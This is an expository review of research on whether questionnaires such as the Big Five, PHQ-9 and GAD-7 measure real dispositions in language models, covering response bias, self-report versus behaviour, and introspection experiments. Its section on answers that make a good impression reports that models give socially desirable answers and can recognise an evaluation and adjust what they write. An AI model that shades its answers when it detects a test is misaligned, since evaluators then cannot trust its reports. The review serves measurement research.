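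On the Big Five questionnaire, answers to two equivalent prompts typically differed by about half a point to a full point on the five-point scale. Changing the instructions and labels usually affected the answers more than paraphrasing the item or the character's description. The character had more influence in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters, irrelevant changes to the prompt explained more of the variation than the character did on some items.

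The frontier models of 2026 are far larger, and some evidence suggests that training makes answers steadier. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models before and after instruction training, using three general prompts and three levels of randomness. Training reduced variability in Big Five scores by 40%.

Contreras found even greater stability in 2026 models when the questions stayed the same, with scores from separate runs correlating at 0.965 or more. But Contreras also tested the same tendencies in two formats, using both direct statements to agree or disagree with and scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model can therefore give the same answer 30 times and still appear to have a different character when the format changes.

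### Whether the items belong together

Serapio-García and colleagues have since extended their work to 18 models, and it remains the best-known evidence that personality questionnaires work for models. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) also supports using them, reporting that older GPT and Llama models had acceptable results on most tests of validity and that newer versions of each did better.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. According to Contreras's summary of this line of work, models tended to agree with items regardless of their content, and the items did not form the five expected groups, although Cronbach's alpha was high.

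Meyer and colleagues explain how a high alpha can be misleading. Personality questionnaires often contain forward items, such as "I worry about things", and reverse items, such as "I keep my cool". A neurotic person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Someone who tends to choose high numbers agrees with both. Their model of an answer is:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, k is 1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items, θ is the trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. If F is a respondent's average on forward items and R the average on reverse items, the two quantities can be estimated separately:

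trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a person averages 4.2 on forward neuroticism items and 1.9 on reverse items, on a scale from 1 to 5. The person's trait estimate is 4.15 and the bias is 0.05. A model that averages 4.2 and 4.0 has a trait estimate of 3.1, close to the midpoint, and a bias of 1.1. With forward items alone, both would score 4.2 and look equally neurotic.

Meyer and colleagues gave a questionnaire of this kind to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the averages on forward and reverse items correlated at −0.82 among people, as they should. Among the models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with the forward items also tended to agree more with the reverse ones. Across the five traits, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of that between people.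 Five of the models gave the same answer to every item.

Such a large share could also arise if all the models had the same strong personality, because their traits would then vary little. But most of the models' trait estimates were near the midpoint, which makes this unlikely.

The researchers then examined 29 questionnaires and decision tasks. When all or nearly all the items pointed in the same direction, alpha among the models was between 0.85 and 0.96. When half the items were reversed, the average correlation between items fell to about zero for the models, but people's answers remained consistent.

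This is a serious problem for the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, because every item on both describes a symptom and a higher answer always means a worse state. A model that tends to choose "nearly every day" will look consistently depressed or anxious, and no one can tell from its answers alone whether they reflect a disposition or just that habit.

Stronger models had less response bias. On a measure where the average person scored 0.09, the ten proprietary models averaged 0.23 and the open models 0.48. The ten included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, so stronger models still show some bias. Ten models are too few to estimate its size precisely, and the headline percentages mostly describe open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

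Questionnaires written for humans may be unsuitable for models. "I like to go to parties", for example, makes little sense for a chatbot. Contreras therefore wrote items about habits that models could have, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests, and reversed about half of them. The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors were almost the same in both halves of the data, and alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor. The whole structure fitted badly in a strict test, with a comparative fit index of only 0.528. Still, this is the best recent evidence that models' answers can have a repeatable structure when the questions suit them.

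That structure may differ from the one a questionnaire was designed to measure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, values and well-being. A single component explained 47.1% of the variation in questionnaire scores. Models at one end agreed more readily with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences, and models at the other end with socially desirable statements.

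Scores on this component ranged from −10.3 to 8.1 and differed greatly even between models from the same company. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.3. The interpretation of the component is only partial, because human ratings of the items' content explained 22% of the variation in how strongly items were related to it.

A model that admits to hopelessness or worthlessness on the PHQ-9 both claims an inner experience and makes a bad impression. How readily a model describes itself as having feelings could therefore strongly affect its score. Two models might differ by ten points for this reason.

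### Answers that make a good impression

A model may also recognise a personality test and give flattering answers. Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave socially desirable answers to Big Five questionnaires, and Contreras says this bias grows with capability. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models can recognise an evaluation and adjust what they write. But the high scores in PsAIch showed that models don't always give flattering answers when they recognise a test.

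Training can produce flattering answers even if the model doesn't recognize the test. Han's team found that models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic after instruction training than before it. We would expect this profile because developers want helpful, even-tempered assistants.

A model that always gives the desirable answer will deny that it worries and agree that it keeps its cool, just as a calm respondent would, so reverse items don't solve this problem. Its answers would also pass the test of structure. They might even be true, since a model trained to be agreeable may well act agreeably. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence of what the model does.

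### Self-reports and behaviour

Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-trained models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control, and then tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's conflicting opinion, to test whether it would change its answer. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

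About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of its links went in that direction. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to the user.

Broad traits predict single actions poorly in people too, with correlations rarely above 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about the specific behaviour they would then test. Before the card game, for instance, they asked how the model intended to play. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

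The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of prompts, random seeds and other settings. The correlations below therefore show whether a model's answers and actions varied together across those settings, not whether models with higher scores behaved differently from those with lower scores. The last column shows how closely behaviour matched between the two arrangements.

| Behaviour | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
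|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to the user | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, models acted fairly consistently with their answers, except that those that expressed stronger intentions to avoid bias showed more of it. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, models' answers no longer predicted whether they gave in to the user. Their answers stayed fairly similar, so the behaviour had changed. Being asked about a way of acting seems to have led the models to act that way.

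The result for honesty is more encouraging, because the link mostly held after the separation. But only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link across the tasks as a whole. A company can't assume that its chatbot's stated intentions will predict how the chatbot treats users in the next conversation.

Contreras tested whether models that describe themselves differently also behave differently. The 25 models wrote 2,500 answers to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all the answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

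| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Human and model raters agreed reasonably well about how the 25 models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves barely matched either set of ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, though with 25 models even a correlation of 0.40 could be due to chance.

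The responsiveness result is a reason for caution about using language models as judges. Models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with other models' ratings, but at only 0.18 with ratings by human readers of the same kind of material. A researcher who used only the model ratings would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant, and it was one of several comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

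Models may still have stable habits. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user and recorded 23 features of how they worked, such as whether they asked questions first or admitted uncertainty. A profile built from about nine tasks was enough to identify the same model from its profile on the remaining tasks 80% of the time, compared with about 6% by guessing.

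Song and colleagues then asked 14 of the models how they usually behave. The models' answers matched their most common behaviour on 50.9% of the features, compared with 33.3% for random choices. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 worst, at 34.8%. The average may overstate the models' self-knowledge, because many assistants share the same habits and a model could beat random guessing by describing a typical assistant.

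The habits were also hard to change. When Song's team told a small Gemma model to adopt its rarest behaviours, the average rate of those behaviours rose from 3.3% to 21.5%. An instruction to use decorative symbols worked almost every time, while one about handling missing information had no effect. Training the same model on Claude Opus 5's work hardly moved its profile towards Claude's. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that changing one aspect of how a model talks or works can leave most of its character unchanged.

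Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for dispositions in a much larger collection of real work. They analysed 27,803 records from 80 models, sampled from 345,667 published records of AI agents. They measured 318 features of the agents' actions and language, and kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. These features formed six factors, including how much an agent planned and how energetic its language was.

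This selection guaranteed some stability, and three-quarters of the features failed it. But the remaining features still show that models differ in lasting ways. The six factors' correlations with the models' Big Five scores averaged only 0.11, ignoring sign. Extraversion and energetic language correlated at 0.07.

Studies of people have found similarly low figures. *Your LLM, Your Style* cites research in which people's self-reports and behavioural measures of the same quality correlated at only about 0 to 0.20, so a correlation of 0.11 is unremarkable. Contreras's results are harder to explain away, because the questions covered the same tendencies that people later rated. For models, at least, observing the behaviour is possible and far more informative than a questionnaire.

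### Reports about inner states

A PHQ-9 item such as "feeling down" is about an internal state rather than a habit, so researchers can't check a model's answer just by watching what it does. But they can create an internal state in the model and test whether the model reports it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used a method called concept injection. Researchers identify a pattern of activity inside a model that represents a concept, add that pattern while the model is processing something else, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. They know the correct answer because they added the pattern themselves.

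Lindsey requires more than a correct answer before calling a report introspective:

- The report must depend on the internal state. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, a type of neural network, because its training data said so, without any inspection of its own workings.
- The model must not infer the state from its own earlier output.
- It must represent the fact that it is in the state before reporting it. If an injected pattern for "love" simply makes the word "love" more likely, that doesn't count.

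Models sometimes reported the injection and occasionally named the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which summarises the research, notes that production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. It also cautions that models detect an injection much more reliably than they identify it, and that an injection can make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Some results suggest that models detect only that something is odd, and can't tell whether the cause is inside them or in the text they received.

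*Latent Introspection* (2026) addresses part of this problem by testing whether Qwen-32B's processing carried information about which of nine concepts researchers had injected earlier. The readings contained between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the concept. Perfectly identifying one of nine equally likely concepts would take about 3.17 bits. A general sense that something was unusual couldn't produce this result, because it wouldn't distinguish one concept from another. The study does not claim that the model has a dedicated ability to monitor itself.

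*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's internal activity at different positions in a text while keeping the text itself the same. The model had to report which position had changed, or that none had. This answer is easier to score than a free description, and because the text was unchanged, the model couldn't find the answer by rereading it. The study concludes that models process information about their internal states and regulate whether to express it before answering.

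These experiments suggest that a model's reports about itself can sometimes depend on its internal states. But they involve artificial patterns, simple questions and states present during the same conversation. Even if a model sometimes detects an injected concept, its answer to whether it has felt hopeless may not depend on its internal states.

### Where the comparison with people fails

A person may misremember the past two weeks or hide a symptom, but those weeks happened before anyone asked, so their answers can be right or wrong. Researchers can therefore compare answers given on a form with answers given to a chatbot and treat differences as errors.

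A model in a new conversation may have no comparable earlier state, and the conversation can help produce the state that the questionnaire then measures. If an interviewer first asks 13 questions about shame and fear, the model's internal activity when it reaches the GAD-7 depends partly on those questions. A perfectly accurate report would still describe a state shaped by the interview, and a neutral interview would produce a different one. Neither score would be a distorted version of a true score from before the interview.

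Interviews can affect people's answers too, as the German headache study found. But a patient with severe insomnia still has it whatever the interviewer's manner, whereas the PsAIch scores fell from moderate anxiety to none when the instructions changed.

A model with memory of earlier conversations has some record of the past two weeks and could look up, for example, how often users had insulted it. But that record contains what the model wrote, and wouldn't show whether anything had bothered it. An answer based on the record would be a judgement about text, like a scoring model's rating of a patient.

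Several PHQ-9 items also lack a clear meaning for a model. It doesn't sleep or eat, so "not at all" is a literally true answer to the item on poor appetite, but it isn't evidence about depression. A total that includes such items can't mean what it does for a person, and neither can the cut-off of 10.

It is also less clear whose disposition a score describes. One model can run thousands of conversations at once under different instructions, and can play an anxious client in one and a cheerful assistant in another. A tendency can usefully be attributed to the model if it appears in all of them, but if it appears only in the therapy sessions, it is better described as a way of answering in that role.

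### A better protocol

Researchers studying a model's dispositions should first specify whether the respondents they compare are runs, characters, models or settings of a single model. They should then vary every condition that shouldn't affect the answers. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists repeated runs, paraphrases, random seeds, tools and the passage of time, and recommends checking that a test works the same way across languages and uses.

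Researchers could give the GAD-7 with two orders of the options, two sets of labels and three roles (client, respondent and the model itself). They could ask each item both in a new conversation and after the other items. With ten runs of each combination, the seven items would produce 1,680 answers per model, which is easily affordable. Each item should include a "does not apply" option.

Because the GAD-7 has no reverse items, the study would need new ones about being calm or at ease. As an easier alternative, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on only half the items, though nobody seems to have tested this. A habit of choosing the highest number would then raise some item scores and lower others, while a real tendency to report anxiety would raise them all.

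The study should report how much each of these choices changed the score, as well as the average. Suppose two models average 4 and 6 on the GAD-7. If changing the role moves either model's score by 13 points, the two-point difference is very little help in predicting how they will answer in practice. If the role moves their scores by only half a point, the difference is worth attention. Averaging across many equivalent prompts, as Schwager and colleagues propose, would reduce the influence of any one wording, but a single average across different roles would hide the most important result, which is how much the role changes the score.

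A model's answers can have a high alpha, or be distinctive enough to identify the model, without reflecting lasting dispositions. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) trains classifiers to identify models from their answers in Chinese and tests them on answers in English, and vice versa. This is a demanding test of whether something persists across languages. But a stable preference for high numbers would also help to identify a model, so the researchers still have to find out what persists.

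Researchers should check the model's behaviour in separate conversations, so that the questionnaire can't prompt it. A model whose questionnaire answers indicate lost interest might give shorter replies, abandon optional work or take on fewer new tasks when it can choose. Researchers should state these predictions beforehand and measure the behaviour with direct counts or human ratings, using other language models as an additional check. They could also run Schulz and Scheuber's prediction test on the questionnaire scores.

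To investigate claims about inner states, researchers could change an internal pattern associated with anxiety while keeping the visible text the same, then test whether both the questionnaire answers and the predicted behaviour change. As a control, they could change an unrelated pattern by the same amount, since any disturbance might make the model more likely to answer yes. A positive result would link the answers to the internal pattern, but it wouldn't show that the model feels anxious.

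The results apply only to the model version tested. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models plan more but use less energetic language than older ones, so even a well-established disposition may not appear in the next release.
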